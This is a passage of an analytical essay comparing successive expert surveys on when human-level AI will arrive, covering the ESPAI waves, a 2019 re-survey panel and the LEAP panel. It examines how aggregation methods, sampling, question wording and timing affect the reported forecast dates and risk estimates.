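Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared their 2019 survey with the 2016 one. They chose to use the median shape and scale partly because earlier research suggested that this method gives more accurate forecasts. For Ana and Ben, the two imaginary respondents from the first section, it would put the 50% point about 35 years away, while averaging their probabilities would put it 22 years away. To keep the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 answers with the same method, which moved the 50% date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058 and the 10% date from 2025 to 2032.

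The three-year difference is enough to reverse the apparent trend. Comparing the published 2061 with the 2060 from the 2019 survey suggests that the forecast for HLMI had moved a year earlier. With the same method for both surveys, it had moved two years later, from 2058 to 2060. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two surveys, so neither change means much. Even with a common method, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the ESPAI waves, because Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions.

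The choice of method can matter more for narrow tasks, where each forecast rests on a few dozen people. The 2016 survey is known for its forecast that AI would write a bestselling book by 2049. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the date from the same survey and got 2059. For beating professional testers at all Atari games, the original method gave a date of about 2025 and the new one late 2033. Readers who compare surveys without accounting for the change of formula could wrongly conclude that experts' forecasts had moved eight or ten years later.

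Two waves are therefore comparable only if they use the same mix of framings and the same analysis. The ESPAI organisers kept both framings and the original method of averaging. The fixed-years version asks about 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI but about 10, 20 and 50 years for everything else, which Grace and colleagues say was an error in an earlier survey that they repeated for consistency. AI Impacts mentions some changes to the order and flow of the questions in 2023, so the match is not perfect.

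The analysis may soon change too. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts plans to use his code for future waves. The code can also run the original method, so the organisers could publish the 2024 results both ways. If they published only a merged median forecast of, say, 2065, many readers would compare it with 2047 and report that experts had become 18 years more cautious. The right comparison would be with 2073, which would show the forecast moving eight years earlier.

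## Comparing the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves

The ESPAI waves share their framings and averaging method, so a change in the published forecast date should mostly come from a change in the answers. Some of that change may come from each wave's new sample, small edits to the questionnaire, or chance. The rest is opinion drift, a real change in what AI researchers believe.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

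| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| People who forecast HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| People who forecast FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

With the 2024 results still unreleased, the series stops in October 2023.

The 50% date for HLMI changed by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then became 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, about fourteen months later. The one-year change is too small to interpret. Grace and colleagues originally reported the 2022 date as 2059, and small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

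The FAOL date moved 26 years later in the 2022 wave, to 2164, and then 48 years earlier in the 2023 wave. Few people forecast FAOL in the first two waves, and the curve is so flat around its 50% point that small differences in probability can shift the date by decades. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, the curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, so a difference of five percentage points shifts the date by about ten years. The 2164 date may therefore be partly a fluke, and if so, the drop after it exaggerates the change in opinion.

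Grace and colleagues tested whether the changes between 2022 and 2023 could be due to chance. They used Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two samples after dropping the most extreme answers at both ends of each. They applied it only to the fixed-probabilities group, whose members had stated their 50% years directly. For HLMI, the average was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years (p = 0.0001). For FAOL, it was 37.5 years shorter, with an interval of 13 to 62 years (p = 0.0052). They report no such test for the changes since 2016.

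The test compares years counted from each survey, so part of the difference is just the time that passed between surveys. Subtracting 1.2 years for this still leaves a drop of about 11 years for HLMI. The test uses people's own answers, so the earlier date is not an artifact of averaging curves. The choice of framing did not produce it either, because the horizon shortened by 12 years in each framing separately.

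The forecasts for narrow tasks changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. If each task had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. By Yuen's test, the change was significant for seven tasks, all towards shorter horizons. After subtracting the 1.2 years, the interval still excludes zero for only one of the seven, writing a bestselling novel or story, though a couple of others come close.

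Most task dates moved later compared with 2016. Grace and colleagues count 15 tasks that moved later and 3 that moved earlier. They describe these 18 as the tasks asked in 2016, but the 2016 survey had 32. The 18 are probably the tasks plotted in their main 2016 chart, which they chose because a short label could describe them accurately. Selecting tasks this way is harmless, but the count leaves out almost half of the 2016 tasks.

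The dates for all four occupations were earlier in 2023 than in 2022, but only the date for AI researchers was also earlier than in 2016. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were still later than in 2016. Experts' forecasts have therefore not moved steadily earlier since 2016. The HLMI date did move earlier, but only after 2022.

### Horizons and target dates

A forecast date stays the same only if the horizon shrinks by one year every year. The table shows the HLMI forecasts respondents would have given if they had kept either the earlier wave's horizon or its date.

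| Wave | Horizon for a 50% chance | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, actual answer | 45 years | 2061 |
| 2022, if people had repeated "45 years" | 45 years | 2067 |
| 2022, if people had kept to 2061 | 39 years | 2061 |
| 2022, actual answer | about 37 years | 2060 |
| 2023, if people had repeated "37 years" | 37 years | about 2060 |
| 2023, if people had kept to 2060 | about 36 years | 2060 |
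| 2023, actual answer | 24 years | 2047 |

(The 2022 horizon and date differ by a year when added up, presumably because of rounding.)

Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave almost the same date as those surveyed in 2016. This result could accurately be reported as "eight years shorter than in 2016", which describes the horizon (the time remaining until that date), or as "almost unchanged", which describes the date itself. The shorter horizon goes against the pattern that Müller and Bostrom described, in which the horizon never shrinks.

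The 10% date moved from 2025 in the 2016 wave to 2029 in the 2022 wave, while the middle of the forecast stayed where it was. The horizon for the 10% date shortened from nine years to seven, but it would have had to shorten to three for the date to remain 2025.

The HLMI horizon was 13 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, and only about one of those years is due to the passage of time. AI Impacts summarised the result as a drop of "1-5 decades" in the expected time to human-level performance, depending on the question. The HLMI horizon fell from 37 to 24 years and the FAOL horizon from 142 to 93, so both fell by about 35%. This suggests that the same change of outlook affected both groups, and that FAOL fell by more years mainly because its horizon was much longer to begin with.

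### Do people just say "ten years"?

The habit of giving round answers may help explain why so many task dates moved later. For about half of the 32 tasks in 2016, the combined forecast reached 50% after 8 to 12 years. If AI researchers tend to say "about ten years" for anything that seems difficult but possible, they would predict the same task by 2026 when asked in 2016 and by 2033 when asked in 2023.

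This explanation predicts that horizons will stay the same from wave to wave. The published numbers allow a check for several tasks.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 date if people had repeated the horizon | 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New song that passes for a given artist's | 10.8 years (2027) | 2034 | 2028 or earlier |
| Working out the physical laws of a virtual world | 14.8 years (2031) | 2038 | 2035 |
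| Bestselling novel or story | 33 years (2049) | 2056 | 2033 or earlier |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 years (2050) | 2057 | 2033 or earlier |
| Publishable mathematical theorems | 43.4 years (2059) | 2066 | 2045 |

All five horizons shrank, three of them by 20 years or more. In 2016 the respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, and in 2023 they expected 30 of the same 32. A habit of repeating the same horizon can't alone explain these answers. It would also have pushed the average task date about a year later between 2022 and 2023, but the date moved a year earlier.

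A weaker version of the idea could still be right. For many tasks the horizon may have shrunk by less than the seven years that had passed because some people kept giving the same round number. Disappointment with progress on those tasks could equally explain this. We can't distinguish the two explanations from the combined forecasts, but we could from the raw answers. If people were answering out of habit, the share who typed exactly "10" should be about the same in each wave, and people in the fixed-years group should keep giving the same probability for "within ten years". Grace and colleagues have put anonymised data online, so someone could check this.

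Forecasts can also move later simply because respondents can't predict a date in the past. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players within 3 years, win the World Series of Poker within 3.6, fold laundry as well as a shop employee within 5.6 and beat the best StarCraft players within 6. All those dates had passed by October 2023, but the organisers kept every old task in the survey, whether or not they thought AI had already managed it. All four tasks are among the 18 in the comparison, so at least four of the 2023 forecasts were bound to be later than in 2016, whatever respondents believed.

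The 2016 task forecasts are also imprecise, because most tasks had only 24 to 47 respondents, compared with about 250 per task in 2023. Some of the change in forecasts since 2016 is probably noise.

### Who answered

The population changed too. The 2016 survey went to 1,634 authors from NIPS and ICML, and 21% responded. In 2022 the organisers invited a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, because they had to share their collected addresses with another survey, and 17% responded. In 2023 they invited everyone they could reach at six venues, and 15% responded.

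The four added venues are the most obvious threat to the comparison, since they brought in researchers from a wider range of specialties. Grace and colleagues compared 2023 answers from the old venues with those from the new ones. The 50% dates differed by a quarter of a year for HLMI, 6.3 years for FAOL, 4.5 years for the Atari games, 1.3 years for telephone banking, and less than 0.6 years for everything else. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the old conferences, so the newcomers could have shifted the overall HLMI date by perhaps a month or two, and the FAOL date by perhaps two or three years of its 48-year change.

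Some of these differences look too small. The forecast dates for the automation of AI researchers differ by only five months, although they are decades away and opinions vary widely. Two random halves of a single sample would usually differ by more. One possible reason is that 529 people had published at both an old and a new venue. Grace and colleagues do not explain how they counted these people, and counting them in both groups would make the groups look more alike than they are. A cleaner check would be to recalculate the 2023 forecast using only people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and compare it with the 2022 result. They do say that this subset had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

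Comparisons within the 2023 wave cannot show how the conferences had changed. The 2022 survey invited a random half of the two conferences' reachable authors, 4,271 people, so there were roughly 8,500 in total, about five times as many as in 2016. Many of them had probably not yet entered the field in 2016. If newcomers hold different opinions from existing researchers, the average can change even if nobody changes their mind. This is a serious problem for comparisons with 2016 but a smaller one for comparing 2022 with 2023, because the authors invited in those two waves had published only a year apart.

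Where respondents studied could matter a great deal. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, the Asian group still expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. Among respondents whose region is known, the Asian share rose from about 33% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Suppose, unrealistically, that nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia. Going from none to 39%, with a difference of 11 years, would bring the overall date forward by roughly four years, leaving most of the 13-year drop unexplained.

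Some groups were less likely than others to reply to the surveys. For 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers working in industry, women and people with at least 1,000 citations were underrepresented by 30 to 40%, and people in Asia by 16%. The 2016 sample had some of the same biases. Its respondents averaged 2,741 citations and its non-respondents 4,528, and women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. Much of the bias that two waves share cancels out when they are compared. Citation counts also had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts in either year.

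These checks cover only what the researchers could look up, and they report no equivalent for 2022, so we can't use them to tell whether people with long timelines were less inclined to reply in 2023 than a year earlier. Such a change is plausible after a year of headlines about AI, but there is some indirect evidence against it. The proportion of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive was 8% in 2016 and 7.6% in 2023, so enthusiasts did not make up a larger share of the sample.

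Respondents who quit partway through are a smaller concern for the timing questions. Only 73% finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, but in both waves about 90% gave a usable forecast for either HLMI or FAOL.

Most of the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 is probably due to a change in experts' opinions, unless non-response changed in a way nobody measured. The evidence that opinions have changed since 2016 is much weaker, because the population of researchers had grown so much and the early samples were small.

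### Edits to the questionnaire

Between 2016 and 2022 the organisers made minor edits to some task descriptions to keep them accurate. The only differences AI Impacts lists for 2023 are the extra venues, the changes to question order, and new questions, including a version of the extinction question with a 100-year limit. Seven of the 39 tasks were new, so only 32 have a 2022 forecast.

The paper on the 2016 wave states that the fixed-years questions asked about 10, 25 and 50 years. The later waves used a different set of years, supposedly kept from 2016 for consistency, so one of the two accounts must be wrong. If the years did change after 2016, the fitted curves would differ slightly for that reason alone.

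The analysts also handled answers of "never" differently. In 2022 they replaced them with the largest number of years any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. This should barely change the 50% date, because a respondent who answered "never" has a near-zero probability for this century either way.

The waves are not fully independent. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 invitation linked to the 2016 survey, and the 2023 invitation linked to both earlier ones. Anyone who followed the links could have seen the previous dates and given similar ones. If this had an effect, it would have made the waves more alike, so it can't explain a sudden drop.

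### Views on risk

The answers about how good or bad HLMI would be changed on a different schedule from the dates.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean probability | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median probability | 20% | 10% | 10% |
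| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, mean | – | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same through loss of control, mean | – | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, but the share of respondents who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. That fall is too large to be chance, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. But the two questions that asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment show no such fall. On the broader one, the mean rose by half a point, with a margin of error of about four points. If researchers had become much less worried about extinction, their answers to these two questions should have fallen too.

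Dropouts may explain part of the fall in the mean probability of the worst outcome, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about long-run outcomes, while in 2023 nearly everyone did, since it could not be skipped. Even on the extreme assumption that the 179 missing people would all have put the worst outcome at 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 2023 figure.

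The order of the questions may also explain the lower mean. In 2023, half of the respondents rated their concern about harms such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control before dividing their probabilities among the long-run outcomes. The question about harms appears to have been new that year. People who had just considered a list of mostly lesser harms may have moved some probability from "extremely bad" to merely "bad". If so, the fall should be concentrated in that half of the sample. Grace and colleagues don't report the halves separately, so it's unclear whether the lower mean reflects a change in opinion at all.

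The clearest changes in attitude came between 2016 and 2022, when the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved and the share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose by 19 percentage points. Over the next fourteen months, that share rose by only two points, while the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers had therefore become more cautious about AI before they started to expect HLMI much sooner. Other opinions barely changed. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI.

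### Was it ChatGPT?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost four months after the 2022 fieldwork ended and ten months before the 2023 fieldwork began. Differences between the two waves may not be due to the launch, even though it fell between them.

If the samples are comparable, the surveys do at least show that forecasts changed faster after the summer of 2022 than in the years before. If the HLMI date had moved steadily from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023, it would have been about 2049 by the summer of 2022, and the horizon would then have shortened by only three or four years before the next wave. By Yuen's test, the actual shortening was 7.6 years or more.

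The surveys can't show when opinions changed between the 2022 and 2023 waves. They could have shifted within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or a little every month. The longer gap between the 2016 and 2022 waves is even less informative, because forecast dates could have moved later and then earlier again without either wave showing it. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey makes a large swing in the first three years less likely, but no survey in the series covers the next three.

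Too much else happened between the 2022 and 2023 waves to attribute changes in the answers to ChatGPT alone. Grace and colleagues list GPT-4, Google's Bard, Bing's AI chat and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and the first moves towards regulation in several countries. Every respondent experienced all of these events, so there is no comparison group that saw the others but not ChatGPT.

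The task forecasts partly test whether progress in language models changed people's minds. If it did, forecasts about language should have moved more than forecasts about games and robots, and to some extent they did. Five of the seven tasks with significant changes involve text or speech: writing a bestseller, answering questions that have no settled answer, answering open-ended factual questions, transcribing speech and translating speech from subtitled films. The horizon for a bestseller fell by about six years. The horizons for StarCraft, Atari games and assembling LEGO got slightly longer, but not significantly. One exception to the pattern is the forecast for a robot outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres, which also became significantly earlier.

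This makes language models a plausible cause, but it doesn't show whether respondents were reacting to ChatGPT's launch, GPT-4, or the research that led to both. There is also little sign that they saw a sudden acceleration in their own areas. The share who reported faster progress in the second half of their time in their area was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. Many may have been reacting to developments elsewhere in the field, or to the attention the field was getting.

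## What happens when the same experts are asked again

Surveying a new sample can move the average date by years, even if no one changes their forecast. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect HLMI in 2040 and the other half in 2080. A survey that reaches equal numbers of both will give an average of 2060. If the next survey happens to reach seven early forecasters for every three late ones, the average will be 2052. A panel, which asks the same people each time, would give the same average in both surveys.

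A panel also measures change more precisely than fresh samples of the same size. Researchers disagree by decades, and this disagreement adds noise to both sides of a comparison between two fresh samples. In a panel, each person's first answer serves as the baseline for the second. If n people answer each time and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the change in the average is

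2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, which is zero for two unrelated samples. With a correlation of 0.8, 50 panellists measure a change as precisely as 250 new people in each wave. If people more or less make up a number each time, the correlation might be only 0.3, and the 50 panellists would be only as precise as about 70 new people per wave.

Panels also have drawbacks. The people who drop out may hold different views from those who stay. Answering the first survey can change people's answers to the second, because it makes them think about a question they had ignored, or because they remember their old answer and want to be consistent. A panel also gradually stops resembling its field, because it includes none of the researchers who enter after it is recruited.

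### The 49 researchers from 2016

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues went back to respondents from the 2016 ESPAI, which was, as far as they knew, the first attempt to ask the same people again for forecasts of AI progress. Only 84 of the 352 original respondents replied, and 49 (14% of the 352) gave usable HLMI forecasts in both years. These 49 saw the same definition of HLMI and the same question framing both times.

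The researchers also invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. They received 524 responses, 289 of them with a usable HLMI forecast. They gave this new sample the looser definition of HLMI, which sets the threshold at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

| Chance of HLMI | The 49 panellists in 2016 | The same 49 in 2019 | Full 2016 sample | Fresh 2019 sample (looser definition) |
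|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2037 | 2042 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2062 | 2076 | 2058 | 2060 |
| 90% | 2105 | 2134 | 2106 | 2107 |

(All four columns use the same method of combining answers, which gives 2058 for the full 2016 sample instead of the published 2061.)

The panel's 50% date was 14 years later in 2019 than in 2016, while the date from fresh samples moved by only two years. The panellists expected to wait 46 years in 2016 and 57 years in 2019.

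Dropouts can't explain that shift, because both dates come from the same 49 people. But dropouts may explain why the panel's 2016 forecast was later than the full sample's. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who had expected HLMI much sooner than others in 2016, made up 29% of those who did not reply in 2019 but only 14% of those who did. The share with American degrees was 28% among those who replied and 15% among the rest. Citation counts and the proportion of men were nearly the same in both groups. When Zhang and colleagues considered all these characteristics together, none significantly predicted who would reply.

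The 14-year shift was not statistically significant. In a randomisation test that shuffled the labels "2016" and "2019" many times, the shuffled curves differed as much as the real ones about 10% of the time. With so few people, the shift could easily be noise, but the panel was also too small to rule out a real change of that size.

The supplement to the paper shows that the shift came mainly from 22 people. The other 27, who named years, barely changed their answers. Their median wait for a 50% chance went from 47 years to 40, which as a date is a move from 2063 to about 2059. The 22 people in the fixed-years group, who gave probabilities, had become much more sceptical:

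| Chance of HLMI within | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| 40 years | 22% | 10% |

These probabilities should have risen slightly if people had kept to their original dates, since "within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the 2016 survey and by 2039 in the 2019 survey. The change in this group was significant when the two groups were tested separately (p = 0.026), and the change in the other group was not (p = 0.86). But running two tests gives two chances of a false positive, and the standard correction for this doubles the smaller p-value to 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

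The 2076 date also depends heavily on the fitted curves. At least half of the fixed-years group gave HLMI a 10% chance or less within 40 years, so their 50% dates lie far beyond any year they were asked about. The organisers assigned the two framings at random in 2016, so a real change of opinion should have appeared in both groups. It did not appear in the larger group, which is a good reason to doubt the 14-year change.

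### What the two samples can tell us

The 2019 results can't show that veterans had become sceptical while newcomers had not, because the two samples forecast different milestones. The fresh sample was given an easier definition, which could account for some or all of the 16 years between 2060 and 2076.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the small move between the fresh samples as a sign that expert opinion was stable, but the easier milestone could have hidden a real change. If the easier definition made the forecast 12 years earlier, and a change in opinion made it 14 years later, the published date would have moved by the two years the researchers found. Nobody knows how much the definition mattered, because the researchers did not randomly assign half of one sample to each definition.

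The 2022 ESPAI wave returned to the original definition with a fresh sample and produced a forecast of 2060, almost the same as the 2061 forecast from 2016. If researchers in general had shifted their forecasts 14 years later by 2019, they must have shifted them back by 2022. It seems more likely that the change was limited to the 49 panellists or was mostly noise.

The forecasts for narrow tasks are also hard to reconcile. In the fresh sample, 13 of the 18 repeated tasks had earlier dates than in 2016, including writing a bestselling novel (25 years earlier) and a top performance in the Putnam mathematics competition (29 years earlier). The dates moved earlier even though the 2019 survey asked when a task would be "achieved and made public", a stricter test than feasibility. But the fixed-years questions had also changed, from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10, which may have led respondents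 to think of earlier dates.

Panellists who named years gave later dates for tasks than they had in 2016 (p = 0.04), though the stricter wording could explain this. Fewer than ten panellists had forecast any given task in both years, so the researchers tested the tasks only as a group. They found no significant change across both framings.

Sixty-eight panellists were asked in both 2016 and 2019 how good or bad they expected HLMI to be. On a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), their average answer was 0.48 in 2016 and fell by less than 0.01 in 2019. Among everyone surveyed in 2019, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in all three published ESPAI waves. Since the panellists' average outlook had barely changed, the lower figure may be due more to who answered in 2019 than to experts changing their minds.

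### A panel with monthly surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They chose a panel partly because views on AI can change over time, and they plan to continue the surveys for at least three years.

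In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Unlike ESPAI, LEAP looks for prominent people whom a policymaker might consult. Its recruitment lists contained about 4,000 experts, so fewer than one in ten took part.

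People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. The researchers weight the answers to correct for these and other differences, and report that this hardly changes the results. Weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents who have the same recorded characteristics.

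Each monthly survey has five or six questions and takes experts a median of 44 minutes. They earn $2,000 for a full year of participation, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. Even so, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves. It fell by only 4% between the second and third, probably because most people who disliked the task had already left.

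Being surveyed repeatedly is also likely to influence the panellists. They can compare their forecasts with those of others once the results are out, and later see how accurate they were. This may well improve their forecasts, but after a year or two of practice and feedback, they will no longer be typical of experts who have never joined a panel. The organisers could measure this effect by putting the same question to a fresh group of experts at the same time.

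### The first repeated question

In its first wave, in summer 2025, LEAP asked panellists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" (such as credit cards), Level 8 a technology of the century (electricity), and Level 9 a technology of the millennium (agriculture). Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities they gave.

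The organisers repeated the question in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of 0.20 is equivalent to everyone moving 20 percentage points of probability from one level to the next. The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

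Individual changes were much larger than the change in the average. Of the matched participants, 15% raised their expected level by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Two fresh samples would have shown only the small net increase. Some of this movement must be noise, since few people give exactly the same probabilities twice. LEAP could estimate the noise by asking some panellists the same question again after a week, when hardly any would have reason to change their minds.

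The average increase is probably not just chance. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, these percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points and a margin of error of about 0.1 for the average change across all 264 people. That average is between the experts' 0.20 and the superforecasters' 0.39.

LEAP also kept far more of its participants than the 2019 panel. At most 399 experts and superforecasters took part in the first wave, so at least about two-thirds answered again nine months later. Regular payment and a much shorter gap between surveys probably both helped.

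This is the best evidence so far that individual experts have recently come to expect a larger impact from AI. It doesn't show how far they would have moved a date for HLMI. Someone might expect AI to matter more by 2040 because companies are adopting it faster, without expecting machines to do every task any sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave. The published highlights cover catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, and include no second repeat.

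### Has the date moved from 2047 to 2050?

The same wave in spring 2026 asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the median expert gave 2050. That is three years later than the 2047 from the 2023 ESPAI wave, but the two surveys differ in almost every important way, so the gap doesn't show that experts now expect AGI later.

| | ESPAI 2023 | LEAP, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Authors at six AI venues | Prominent computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy experts |
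| Tasks | Every task, including physical ones | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th percentile of professionals |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
| Availability | Feasible | Commercially available |
| Condition | Science continues without major disruption | AGI arrives before 2100 |
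| What counts as arrival | The machines exist | More than half of LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists |
| 50% date | 2047 | 2050 |

Some of these differences should make the LEAP date earlier, because a system could meet the AGI definition without being able to do physical tasks such as folding a shirt, and could cost several times as much as the people it outperformed. Others should make it later, because a company has to sell the system and most experts have to be persuaded. A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the milestone differently again, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

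Panellists first gave the probability that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this would happen, and the median answers were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who gave all these median answers would put the overall chance at 80% × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 80% × 75% = 60% by 2065, so it would reach 50% around 2057. A journalist could therefore report a 50% chance by either 2050 or 2057 from the same answers, depending on whether the figure assumes that a majority will agree before 2100.

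The mix of professions may matter less than expected, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy experts in the first three waves. LEAP reports a median and ESPAI an average curve, but this difference probably also matters little, because the two were close at 50% in Adamczewski's reanalysis.

These effects can't all be added up, so the comparison can't show whether opinion moved later, earlier or not at all. The superforecasters' median of 2047 matches the ESPAI date exactly, but that is no more meaningful than the experts' three-year gap. LEAP's own repeated question is some evidence against a move to later dates, since the panellists had come to expect more from AI by 2040. The easiest way to find out would be to ask the LEAP panel ESPAI's HLMI question, or to repeat the AGI question in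 a later wave.

### Forecasting a vote

Asking panellists to predict what the panel will say has already caused confusion. In the first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The first release of the paper by Murphy and colleagues, copies of which are still online, states that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, as if the survey had asked how likely each scenario was.

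titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why this matters, crediting another user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake. A vote share is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

In titotal's example, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects about 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and about 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The best forecast of the vote share, under the scoring rule LEAP used, is the average of the two possibilities:

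0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

The expert would therefore answer 35%, although they believe the chance is 23%. An expert with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance, whereas one who trusted the panel to be unanimous and correct would believe the chance was 23%. The published average is compatible with very different beliefs about AI.

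Many respondents probably didn't do this calculation. The question runs to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some respondents may have given their own probability and others a vote share, in which case the average mixes the two.

After the criticism, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the researchers can count the panel's votes, score the forecasts against them and reward accuracy. He also argued that the panel's collective judgment is more useful than one stubborn member's opinion, and that the mistake has little effect on the report's main findings.

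The argument about scoring is a good one, and titotal accepts it for some of the questions. The suggested remedy is to keep the vote question for scoring but also ask experts for their own probability. That would be especially valuable in a panel. If the average answer rose from 23% to 30% in a later wave, the extra question would help show whether panellists had changed their own views about AI or their expectations of how other panellists would vote. The AGI question has a similar weakness, and it asks about votes that may be decades away, when few of the current panellists may still be taking part.

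Bouchard also objects to the scenarios. Even the slow one has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. Someone who expects less than that has no suitable option, and may take the slow scenario as a hint about the least progress it is reasonable to expect.

### When the survey itself takes months

A single wave can also mix opinions formed at different times. LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours, close to the median expert's end-of-year forecast of 3.4 hours. Only panellists who answered in those last three days could have taken the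 published result into account.

Fieldwork for a 2025–26 survey of economists on AI and the economy lasted four months, and the organisers let participants update their answers, which lets early respondents take later events into account. An unchanged forecast could mean that an economist had reconsidered it and still agreed, or that they had not looked at it again. Asking everyone to confirm or revise their forecast in the final week would distinguish these cases. If the organisers also kept the original answers with their dates, they would have a small panel within a single survey, and could see how far economists' opinions had moved in four months.

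## How the forecasts compare with what AI has since done

The 2016 wave is now old enough to test. For 28 of its 32 narrow tasks, the median respondent who named years gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do the task within ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026. The later waves are more recent, but AI has already done some things their respondents expected to take decades.

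### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

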